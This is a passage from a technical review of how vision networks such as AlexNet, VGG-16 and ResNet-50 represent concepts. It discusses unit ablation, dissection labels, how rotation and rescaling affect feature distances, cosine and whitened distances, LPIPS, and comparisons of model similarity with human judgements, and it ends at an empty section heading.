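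Researchers can also remove the background before training. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues pasted patches showing heads, torsos or legs onto random noise and learned concept directions from the results. They then ranked ordinary photographs by the cosine similarity between their activations and each direction, and checked whether different layers produced similar rankings. Similar concepts appeared at similar relative depths in three networks that locate objects, despite the networks' different designs. The noise rules out pasture as a cue, but it also makes the training images very different from photographs.

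Ordinary probes seem to capture part of the intended concept. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues applied TCAV to their "dog" directions, a step towards "dog" raised the scores of dog breeds for about 70% of images, while the scores of most other classes rose for close to 50%. Several late layers showed no such difference for dogs. They suggest that later layers may give more accurate probes whose directions fit the concept less well, although they did not study this systematically. If so, choosing a layer for its probe accuracy could mean choosing one where the concept is harder to separate from its surroundings.

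### The dispute over class-selective units

To test whether a network uses a unit, researchers remove it, usually by setting its activation to zero for every image, and measure the change in accuracy. This is called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to find out whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

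selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for ambulances and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class.

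A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from removing a unit was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, meaning that removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, there was also no sign that selective units mattered more. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

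This conclusion does not apply directly to the units labeled by dissection. A snow detector could have low class selectivity if many classes contain snow, and Morcos and colleagues say they did not test selectivity for such features. They also measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a single class.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked for such effects in an AlexNet trained on Places365. Removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. These two classes account for about half of the overall drop, since 0.2 points averaged over 365 classes is a total of about 73 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for the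 "waterfall" class by 50 points.

For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit reduced accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. The largest drop across 365 classes will be partly due to chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and measured the drop in the worst-affected class. Removing single units caused larger drops than removing random directions, so chance alone does not explain the effect.

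They confirmed that selectivity predicts damage to overall accuracy poorly, but found that it predicts damage to the worst-affected class much better. A unit's overlap score from dissection also predicted this damage, but less strongly, perhaps because units that match a concept contribute to many classes. A simple classifier given a unit's scores for all the concepts correctly predicted which class would lose the most accuracy for 38.7% of units in new copies of the network. Guessing among 365 classes would succeed far less often, so dissection labels contain information about what units are for.

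Removing groups of units had larger effects. Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five units were removed and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

Removing one unit at a time can underestimate its importance if other units do the same job. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed several together. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019), Chen, Ding and colleagues tested for such duplication by generating an image to activate one unit and counting the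 units in the same layer that responded more strongly than that unit. Selective units were the easiest to replace in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, but this relationship weakened with depth and was absent in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. Such duplication may therefore not explain the results for late layers in large networks.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needs selective units in the first place, because the network trained with those units in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead:

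loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α encourages them. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two percentage points. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Encouraging selectivity made every network less accurate.

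Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only moved class information from single units into combinations of units. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen in those too. Applying the penalty only to the last three layers gave similar results. A layer can therefore support accurate classification without any units devoted to single classes, at least in these small networks.

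Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity in a ResNet-50 throughout its training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first pass through the data. It soon fell in the early and middle stages but stayed high in the last stage.

They then removed units in groups, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle stages, this did less damage than removing units in random order. In the last stage it did more, at every point in training. This differs from what Morcos and colleagues found for late layers, most likely because Ranadive and colleagues removed many units together, leaving no close substitutes. Feature vectors usually come from this last stage or the layer after it, where class-selective units seem to matter.

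### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues combined ablation with dissection in 2020, using the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They removed each of the layer's 512 units in turn and measured how much worse the network became at telling one class, such as ski resorts, from all the others. They ranked the units by this drop on training images and tested the ranking on new images, without retraining the network after a removal.

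The four most important units for ski resorts had the dissection labels snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows the effect of removing units in groups. The ski resort test weights ski resorts and other scenes equally, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For all 365 classes, guessing would give 0.27%.

| Units left in the layer | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
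| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could barely recognise ski resorts after 20 of its 512 units were removed, but its accuracy over all classes fell by less than one percentage point. When only those 20 units were kept, it recognised ski resorts almost as well as before but lost nearly all its ability to classify other scenes.

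Bau and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the ski resort experiment for each of the 365 classes. Removing the 20 units most important to a class reduced accuracy for that class to an average of 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of just 3.6 points. The sets of units for different classes could overlap.

These results are strong evidence that the network uses a small group of units for each class, but weaker evidence that it uses the concepts in the units' labels. Bau and colleagues chose the units for their effect on accuracy and looked at the labels afterwards. The labels of the units chosen for ski resorts make sense, but a unit labelled "snow" might respond to any large white surface, and removing it would reduce accuracy just as much.

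Two other findings support the labels. Units that were among the four most important for many classes tended to have higher overlap scores than units that were important for one class or none, as one would expect if the network recognises scenes by objects that several kinds of scene share. Bau and colleagues also altered a ski-resort photograph very slightly to make the network classify it as a bedroom. The change reduced the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and increased those of the bed, head and sofa units.

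The most direct test of labels used a generator trained to produce pictures of churches. Here Bau and colleagues did choose units by label, taking the 20 with the highest overlap scores for trees. Removing them reduced the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3% and left other objects, such as buildings, unchanged. The same experiment would be harder to interpret in a classifier, which outputs a class rather than a picture in which one can measure the trees.

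The other 492 units may still have contained information about ski resorts, despite the fall to 53.5%. The later layers had been trained with all 512 units and were not retrained after the 20 were removed. A new probe trained on the remaining units might still recognise ski resorts well.

### Presence and use in the feature space

A successful probe shows that a boundary in the feature space separates most images with a concept from most images without it. Its accuracy depends on which side of the boundary each image lies, and hardly at all on how far apart the two groups are. Suppose images with and without dogs differ by 1 along the dog direction, with no overlap, while two typical images differ by 50 in other directions. A probe could classify every image correctly, because it can give the dog direction a large weight. Ordinary Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, so a dog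 in only one of two typical images would increase the distance between them from 50 to √(50² + 1²), or about 50.01.

Ablation identifies units that have a large effect on the output, but those units differ between classes. A feature distance in VGG-16's last convolutional layer includes all 512 units for every pair of images. The network hardly needs 492 of those units to recognise a ski resort, though without them it can no longer tell most other scenes apart. They may respond to cars, people or furniture, and two photographs of ski resorts can be far apart in feature space because only one of them shows a car park.

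## Why labelled units do not by themselves make distances meaningful

Labels on a layer's units do not by themselves make its distances meaningful, because it is possible to remove most of the labels without changing any distance, or to change the distances without changing any label. Neither change affects the network's output.

### Rotating the units of AlexNet

Bau and colleagues wanted to know whether single units are easier to interpret than mixtures of units. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had reported that random mixtures of late units were as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, almost any mixture would match some concept, and a label on a single unit would mean little.

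The test used an AlexNet trained on Places205. At each position of the conv5 maps, the 256 units produce a list *a* of 256 activations. Bau and colleagues replaced this list with

r = Qa

where Q is a random rotation, a grid of 256 × 256 numbers that turns the whole feature space without stretching it. Each entry of *r* is a mixture of all the original units. When they dissected these mixtures as if they were units, they found 80% fewer unique detectors. They also rotated the layer only part of the way, and the number of detectors fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on Places365 and on ImageNet. Both lost many detectors, and the Places365 network, which had more to begin with, lost more.

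The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it exactly. If *a* is the original activations, *r* the rotated ones, Qᵀ the reverse rotation and *g* the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) equals g(a) for every image. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether a network could learn from rotated activations without being given the reverse rotation. They froze an AlexNet up to the pooling step after conv5, reset the three layers above it and retrained those layers on Places365. Accuracy rose from 50.3% before retraining to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

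Single units in a trained network therefore match concepts far more often than random mixtures of units do. This is good evidence that the labels describe something real, but the network can classify scenes just as well without single units that match concepts.

### Distances before and after rotation

Bau and colleagues did not discuss distances, but the effect of their rotation on distances follows from the definitions. Applying a rotation and then its reverse changes nothing, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. For the feature vectors *a* and *b* of two images,

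‖Qa − Qb‖² = (a − b)ᵀ QᵀQ (a − b) = (a − b)ᵀ (a − b) = ‖a − b‖²

The rotation preserves all Euclidean distances, lengths and angles, so it also preserves cosine distances. This holds whether the feature vector lists every position of the maps or averages each map, since averaging rotated maps gives the same result as rotating the averages. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, lists the transformations that preserve distances and angles.

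Suppose a layer has two units, "dog" and "grass". A photograph of a dog indoors produces the activations (3, 0), and a photograph of a dog on a lawn produces (3, 4). Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives two new units, (dog + grass)/√2 and (grass − dog)/√2. The photographs' coordinates become roughly (2.1, −2.1) and (4.9, 0.7). Neither new unit detects dogs or grass, but the distance between the photographs is still 4.

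The distance between any two images is the same in the original and rotated versions of AlexNet's layer, although the original has five times as many unique detectors. If distances in the original layer reflect meaning, distances in the rotated layer reflect it equally well, so the labels on the units cannot be what makes the distances meaningful.

The rotated layer still contains the nameable concepts, as directions instead of single units, and a probe could find them. But this is a weaker claim than the one about units. A distance also depends on how far apart images lie along each of those directions, which dissection does not measure.

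### Rescaling one unit

The opposite case needs only one unit. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive constant *c* makes its activation *c* times as large for every image, because replacing negative sums with zero works the same way at any scale. Dividing its outgoing weights by *c* cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same input as before. In ResNet-50, shortcuts connect a unit in the last stage to its counterparts in neighbouring blocks, so one has to rescale them all together, but the result is the same.

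The unit also keeps its dissection label. Dissection sets the threshold at a fixed quantile of the unit's own activations, so multiplying the activations by *c* multiplies the threshold by *c* too. The same pixels pass the threshold, so the unit's overlap with every concept is unchanged.

The distances do change. Add a third photograph, C = (1, 0), in which the dog unit responds more weakly and there is no grass:

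| | A | B | C | Distance from A to B | Distance from A to C | Nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | (3, 0) | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 4 | 2 | C |
| "Grass" multiplied by 0.1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 2 | B |

Both networks classify every image identically, and both have a dog unit and a grass unit with the same overlap scores, but the photograph closest to A in feature space differs between them. Someone who knew only the outputs and the unit labels could not tell which photograph is closest to A in a given network.

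Rescaling is one of many ways to change a classifier's features without changing its probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) considers classifiers that, like those described here, compute class scores as weighted sums of a feature vector's entries. If two such classifiers always give the same probabilities, their feature vectors must be related by an invertible linear map, which is a reversible combination of rotations and stretches. The proof requires the class weights to vary in every direction of the feature space, which is possible only if there are more classes than entries in the vector.

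ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet does not meet that condition, because it has 1,000 classes and its feature vector has 2,048 entries. Differences between the 1,000 lists of class weights span at most 999 independent directions. A feature vector could therefore move in at least 1,049 other independent directions without changing any of the probabilities, and movement in any of them counts towards a feature distance.

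Nielsen and colleagues also show that nearly identical predictions guarantee even less. They construct two classifiers that arrange the same classes in different orders around the feature space, so classes that are neighbours in one are far apart in the other. As the class weights grow, the difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero, but the arrangements stay different. Some networks they trained on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well but had dissimilar features, apparently for a related reason.

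### How training fixes the scale

Nobody rescales units at random in practice, and the scale of units affects training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue from this, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, that distances should be taken seriously. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains a network, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a layer's activations changes what the next layer learns. They also observed that the activations of networks trained from different random starting weights vary most in similar ways, which makes distances between images similar across networks. They call these distances meaningful, citing the success of methods that use them to generate images and transfer artistic styles.

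Weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights, also restricts the scale. If the squares of a unit's incoming weights add up to *u*² and those of its outgoing weights to *v*², rescaling the unit by *c* changes its part of the penalty to

c²u² + v²/c²

This is smallest when c² = v/u, which makes the two terms equal. Training with weight decay therefore favours one scale for each unit, but it does so because that scale keeps the weights small, and nothing in the formula represents what the unit detects.

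Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much such pressures determine the hidden layer in two-layer linear networks, which can be solved exactly. One task was to learn where items belong in a hierarchy of categories. Many different hidden layers solved it perfectly, including one in which the items' feature vectors traced the outline of an elephant. The solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights all had the same similarities between items, which reflected both the hierarchy and how the inputs were encoded. In the solutions that instead minimised the size of the hidden activations and outgoing weights, the similarities followed the hierarchy.

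They then found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights pushed a network towards such solutions, while requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs did not. Simulations of networks with thresholds gave similar results. Distances in a trained network may therefore reflect its task quite well, but because of how training shaped the whole layer rather than because individual units can be labelled.

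### How much each unit contributes

The squared Euclidean distance between two images is a sum with one term per unit:

d² = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …

For two images drawn at random, the average of each term is twice the variance of that unit's activation, so

average d² = 2 × (variance of unit 1 + variance of unit 2 + …)

A unit's share of the average squared distance is therefore its share of the layer's total variance. Suppose ten of conv5's 256 units have a standard deviation of 10 and the other 246 have a standard deviation of 1. The ten contribute 1,000 of the total variance of 1,246, or about 80%. If those ten respond to colours, or to patterns that people can't name, the distance will mostly measure differences in those colours or patterns, even if the other 246 units all detect objects very well.

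Detector counts don't show differences in scale between units, because dissection removes them by giving each unit its own threshold before scoring. Counts of unique detectors also leave out duplicates. If the 15 dog units in the ImageNet-trained AlexNet rise and fall together, a dog that appears in only one of two images adds 15 terms to the squared distance between them.

Experiments suggest that the share of variance a feature accounts for often does not reflect its importance to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small fully connected networks to report two independent features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases*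 (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes this work, reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for about 5%. Squared distances in that layer therefore give the easy feature roughly ten times the weight of the hard one, although both are equally important to the task.

The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, so the order of learning explains part of it. Features present in 10% of the training examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. If the same is true of photographs, a rare object may have little influence on distances even when the network detects it reliably.

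Lampinen and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. At the final pooling layer, colour accounted for far more variance than shape in plain networks, but shape accounted for more in residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50. Both gaps were smaller at the penultimate layer, which came after the pooling in these networks. When the images contained three objects and the networks also had to compare them, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both kinds of network. Two networks that recognise the same properties can therefore weight them differently in their distances, and the weighting is hard to predict from the architecture alone.

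### Cosine distance, standardising and whitening

Researchers often adjust feature vectors before comparing them. The three usual adjustments each remove a different kind of dependence on scale:

- Cosine distance ignores the length of each image's vector.
- Standardising subtracts each unit's average activation over a set of images and divides by its standard deviation, so every unit has the same variance.
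- Whitening also removes the correlations between units. Euclidean distance after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance.

The table applies them to the dog and grass example, using the three photographs as the set of images for standardising and whitening. Each pair of numbers gives the distances from A to B and from A to C.

| Distance | Changed by rotation? | Changed by rescaling one unit? | Original units | "Grass" multiplied by 0.1 |
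|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | No | Yes | 4 and 2 | 0.4 and 2 |
| Cosine | No | Yes | 0.40 and 0 | 0.01 and 0 |
| Euclidean after standardising | Yes | No | 2.12 and 2.12 | 2.12 and 2.12 |
| Euclidean after whitening | No | No | 2.45 and 2.45 | 2.45 and 2.45 |

Rescaling can still change nearest neighbours under cosine distance. C stays nearest to A in this example, but the nearest neighbour of B, the dog on the lawn, changes if the set includes a photograph of an empty lawn, D = (0, 4). With the original units, the cosine distance from B is 0.2 to D and 0.4 to A, the dog indoors. After the rescaling, it is about 0.87 to D and 0.01 to A, so B's nearest neighbour changes from D to A. Cosine distance also depends on where zero lies. A unit with an activation of 10 in every image adds nothing to Euclidean distances, but it makes all the vectors point in more similar directions.

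Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found the same problem in recommender systems. The models they studied predict whether a user will like an item by multiplying a list of numbers for the user by a list for the item. Scaling one entry up in every item's list and down by the same factor in every user's list leaves the predictions unchanged. Under one common training penalty, all the rescaled versions are equally good solutions, so the cosine similarities between items are arbitrary. In an extreme case, one choice of scale makes every item completely dissimilar to every other.

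Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Different choices of scale produced very different patterns of cosine similarity from the same data. A second penalty, which works like weight decay, allowed only one solution, but they leave open whether that solution gives the best similarities. They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers often have different penalties. They did not test any deep networks, though the rescaling argument shows that a convolutional classifier has the same freedom.

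Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is how people train the models. If training forces every vector to have length 1, rescaling a single entry would break that constraint, so the entries can no longer be rescaled freely. Scaling the vectors to length 1 afterwards does not help, because training has already settled the relative scale of the entries. CLIP and many face-recognition networks are trained with this constraint, but AlexNet and ResNet-50 usually are not. The constraint makes the angles between vectors well defined, but those angles could still reflect colour or background more than the objects in a picture.

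Standardising undoes any rescaling, because a unit's standard deviation changes by the same factor as its activations. It is also the only adjustment in the table that makes the choice of units matter, since rotating the layer before standardising it changes the distances, so the labels are more relevant here than anywhere else. If every unit matched a different concept, standardising would make each concept contribute equally to the average squared distance. In real layers, several units may match one concept and many match none, and standardising gives a good object detector no more weight than a unit that barely varies.

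Whitening removes the effects of rotation and rescaling, and it stops near-duplicate units from counting many times. However, it magnifies directions in which images hardly differ, and these may contain mostly noise. It also needs many images. In the table, A, B and C are all the same distance apart after whitening. This happens when there are too few images for the number of units. For example, whitening 2,048 units using 1,000 images will normally place every pair of those images at the same distance. Kornblith and colleagues prove a related result for measures that compare whole networks, and argue that ignoring scale discards information that is consistent across networks and useful in practice.

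### Object detectors and accuracy on new tasks

The best evidence for a link between labels and useful features is the correlation between a network's number of unique object detectors and the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on its late features. Bau and colleagues found this correlation on action40, a dataset of photographs of people's actions. Zhou and colleagues found it on two scene datasets, indoor67 and sun397, and on an object dataset, caltech256.

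The number of object detectors in a network correlates with how well its features work on new tasks, so it may also correlate with how well its distances work. But the first correlation may largely reflect the gap between supervised and self-supervised networks, and it has exceptions. On action40, as on some sets of object photographs, the ImageNet version of ResNet-152 gave the best features despite having fewer object detectors than the Places365 version. Networks trained on ImageNet also did better on caltech256, while those trained on Places did better on the two scene collections. Bau and colleagues suggest that the concepts a network detects have to suit the new task, and that their number alone is not enough.

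The detectors themselves are unlikely to cause the higher accuracy, because rotating conv5 would remove most of them and leave the accuracy on action40 unchanged. The classifiers were linear support vector machines, which find the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Their predictions depend only on the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them, which rotation preserves. A more plausible explanation is that training on many labelled photographs produces both object detectors and useful features.

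Accuracy is also an indirect guide to distances, because these classifiers, like probes, can magnify small but useful differences, and a plain distance cannot.

### A training penalty built on the last convolutional layer

For these reasons, Schlagenhauf and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer for the penalty that pushed their five networks to rely on different features. They summed all the maps in the layer before comparing networks because units in one network do not correspond to units in another, even when the architecture is the same.

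The sum depends heavily on scale. Doubling one unit's activations and halving its outgoing weights doubles that unit's part of the summed map, while its label and the network's output stay the same. For summed maps *v* and *w* from two networks, the penalty is

α × (cosine similarity of v and w) + β × exp(−‖v − w‖²)

where α and β are constants. The second term shrinks as the Euclidean distance grows. A network could therefore lower it by making all its activations larger and compensating in the next layer, without learning any new features. The cosine term does not have this loophole, because making a whole map larger does not change its direction.

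In their tests of different penalties, using VGG-16 networks and 100 images per class from CIFAR-10, accuracy varied with the formula. The full penalty raised accuracy from 63.5% to 65.2%, but the cosine term alone reached at most 63.9% and the Euclidean term alone at most 64.3%. Structural similarity, a measure designed for comparing pictures, reached 65.0% on the same summed maps. All these versions used the same layer, with the same evidence about its units, so the researchers could not have used that evidence to choose between the distances.

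The gains were larger in some other tests. With ResNets and 100 images per class from miniImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 53.4%. The penalty did not consistently improve defect recognition in photographs of metal surfaces, textiles and machine parts. Schlagenhauf and colleagues attribute this to the lack of distinct objects and parts in those images, which left the networks with few different features to learn.

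## How closely feature distances match human similarity, layer by layer

Unit labels don't show whether distances reflect meaning, so the best evidence comes from tests of the distances themselves. Researchers have looked at which images are close together in feature space and compared distances with people's judgements of which images are alike.

### Neighbours in AlexNet's late layers

The 2012 AlexNet paper included a small test of this kind. For each of five test photographs, Krizhevsky and colleagues found the six training photographs whose penultimate-layer vectors were closest in Euclidean distance. These neighbours generally showed the same kind of thing as the test photograph, such as dogs or elephants in a variety of poses, even though their pixels did not match closely. Five examples are too few to show how often this happens.

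Donahue and colleagues plotted ImageNet's validation photographs using t-SNE, a method that places points on a plane so that close neighbours in feature space stay close, and coloured each point by its broad WordNet category. The categories formed clear clusters when the features came from the first fully connected layer, but not when they came from the first pooling layer. Two older sets of hand-designed features, GIST and LLC, did not separate the categories either.

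The late features also separated indoor from outdoor scenes in SUN-397, a different collection of photographs. Nobody had trained the network to make that distinction, so this is better evidence than clusters of the ImageNet classes, which training pushes apart. Indoor and outdoor photographs differ in light and colour, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole separation, because the first pooling layer also contains light and colour and its distances did not separate ImageNet's broad categories. t-SNE can also make clusters look more distinct than they are.

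### LPIPS and similarity of appearance

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* compared feature distances with about 484,000 human judgements. The researchers took 64-by-64-pixel patches of photographs and made two altered versions of each, for example by blurring it or adding noise. People then chose which version was closer to the original, usually in about three seconds.

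To predict these choices, the researchers developed Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). For an original patch x and an altered patch x₀, the distance is

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_l(h,w) − ŷ₀_l(h,w)) ‖²

Here ŷ_l(h,w) is the list of activations at one position of layer *l*, scaled to length 1, and ŷ₀ is the same list for the altered patch. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each unit's difference by that unit's weight in w_l. The formula averages the squared differences over the H_l × W_l positions in each layer, then adds the averages from all layers.

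Suppose a layer has one position and two units, with scaled activations of (0.6, 0.8) for the original patch and (0.8, 0.6) for the altered one. With both weights set to 1, the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If people hardly notice changes in the second unit, LPIPS might learn a weight of 0.5 for it, which would reduce the distance to 0.2² + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.05. As the rescaling argument showed, training a classifier only partly determines the relative scale of its units. LPIPS sets that scale by fitting the weights to human judgements. For VGG, it uses 1,472 weights, one for each unit in the five layers used.

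The table shows how well different measures matched people's judgments before any weights were learned. If four out of five people preferred one patch, a measure that chose the same patch scored 80% for that example. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| SqueezeNet features (a very small convolutional network) | 68.6% |
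| VGG features | 67.0% |
| FSIM, a standard measure of image similarity | 63.8% |
| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |
| SSIM, another standard measure | 63.1% |

A person agrees with other people only 73.9% of the time because many of the choices are close. A measure that always chose the more popular patch would score higher than a typical person, so 73.9% is not an upper limit. The network features close much of the gap between the pixel measures and human agreement.

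People can choose to focus on colour, shape or something else when they judge similarity, so the researchers also ran a test with correct answers. They showed two patches for one second each and asked whether they were identical. Measures that did well on the first test also did well on this one, with a correlation of 0.928.

These results give little support to the argument from object detectors to distances. LPIPS adds up differences from both early and late layers. Self-supervised networks, including one trained to solve picture puzzles, did about as well as classifiers, although dissection found few object detectors in networks of this kind. Networks with random weights did little better than the pixel measures. Training therefore matters, but it does not seem to require object labels.

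The learned weights slightly improved agreement with human judgements on the output of real image-processing programs, such as those that sharpen video or add colour to grey photographs. The gain was 1.1 percentage points for SqueezeNet, 0.3 for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. Retraining the whole network on human choices improved agreement on the distortions used in training, but transferred less well to the output of these programs.

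"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" uses small patches partly to keep meaning out of the judgements. It gives the example of a red circle, which resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape. In most of the LPIPS tests, people compare versions of the same patch and judge how much its appearance has changed. A distance measure could match these judgements very well and still place a brown dog closer to a brown sofa than to a white dog.

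### Splitting distances into 50 dimensions

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* is a much better test of similarity in meaning. The researchers used 22,248 photographs from THINGS, a collection of everyday objects, with 12 photographs for each of 1,854 kinds of object. They passed these through 162 models, 99 of them convolutional, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For each model, they took the penultimate vectors *z* and turned the Euclidean distance between every pair of images into a similarity between 0 and 1:

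S(i, j) = exp( −‖z(i) − z(j)‖² / 2σ² )

The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance between images. With σ at half the median, two images at the median distance have a similarity of e⁻², or about 0.14. Their similarity is 0.61 at half that distance and almost zero at twice that distance. The analysis therefore depends mostly on images that are fairly close together, which are also the ones that matter for finding nearest neighbours.

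The researchers then looked for 50 numbers per image, none of them negative, that would reproduce these similarities as closely as possible:

S(i, j) ≈ W(i, 1) × W(j, 1) + … + W(i, 50) × W(j, 50)

Each of the 50 positions in the list is a dimension, a property that images can have to different degrees. Suppose there are only two dimensions, one high for food and one high for round things. A pizza has the values (0.8, 0.5), a salad (0.8, 0) and a clock (0, 0.5). The similarity between pizza and salad is 0.64, all from the food dimension. Between pizza and clock it is 0.25, all from the roundness dimension. The method therefore shows what makes two images close in a particular model.

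Unlike unit labels, these dimensions would survive a rotation of the layer, because they describe the distances, whichever units produce them.

To find shared dimensions, the researchers took every pair of models and matched the 50 dimensions of one to the 50 of the other by how similar their values were across the photographs. A dimension's universality is its average match with the other 161 models, corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that every model has an identical dimension. The highest score was 0.54, but even repeated runs of the method on the same model typically agreed only to 0.84.

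### What people saw in the dimensions

The researchers asked people to label 1,059 of the dimensions. For each one, participants saw the 64 photographs with the highest values, no two of them from the same object category. They chose "semantic" if the photographs shared an object or concept, "visual" if they shared only an appearance, "both", or "neither". Four of the dimensions show the range:

| The highest-scoring photographs | Majority label | Universality |
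|---|---|---|
| Close-ups of prepared food | Semantic | 0.30 |
| Green plants, trees and fruit | Both | 0.29 |
| Round objects such as dials and wheels | Visual | 0.15 |
| Animals, food, tools and people with no common theme | Neither | 0.01 |

Participants labelled only 19% of the dimensions as "semantic". They labelled 78% of the least universal dimensions as "neither", compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. They labelled 80% of the most universal dimensions as "semantic" or "both". Dimensions were therefore more likely to be meaningful to people when the models shared them.

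The 19% figure probably understates how much of a typical model's similarity structure concerns meaning. It excludes the "both" group, which includes the green plants. The researchers also chose the 1,059 dimensions by grouping similar ones from all the models and taking one from each group, so a food dimension found in a hundred models might count only once, the same as an uninterpretable dimension found in one. Very narrow dimensions are also hard to recognise, because each category could supply only one photograph. If a dimension responded only to one breed of dog, 63 of its 64 photographs would have to show something else.

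Individual participants agreed with the majority label 65% of the time, so many labels are debatable. The researchers therefore checked the main pattern without using the labels. They tried to predict each dimension from the objects' names, using a language model and WordNet, and separately from simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges. More universal dimensions tended to be easier to predict from the language model's features (correlation 0.62) and from WordNet (0.68), but universality had zero correlation with how well image statistics predicted a dimension. The link between shared dimensions and meaning is therefore unlikely to come from how people assigned the labels.

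### What this means for a raw distance

The most important result for feature distances is that dimensions peculiar to one model, which people usually could not interpret, contributed as much to its similarities as the shared and more meaningful ones. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much worse the remaining 49 reproduced the model's similarities. The size of this drop had almost no relation to universality, with a correlation of 0.01 over all 8,100 dimensions.

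A raw distance includes every dimension, even those people cannot interpret. Two photographs of teapots might match on every dimension that people can name and still be far apart because they differ on several others.

The model-specific dimensions are also less helpful for measuring meaning. In the tenth of dimensions with the lowest universality, about 71% of the variance was between photographs of the same kind of object, while in the tenth with the highest, about 78% was between different kinds. The least universal dimensions therefore mostly separate images of the same kind of object, perhaps by viewpoint, texture or colour. Those differences might be useful for finding near-duplicate photographs, but they add noise to a search for other objects of the same kind.

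These contributions are for the similarities S, which give most weight to nearby images, so the shares could be somewhat different for ordinary Euclidean distance. The 50 dimensions also only approximate the similarities. But there is no obvious reason why either limitation would remove the uninterpretable part from the raw distance.

### Odd-one-out choices

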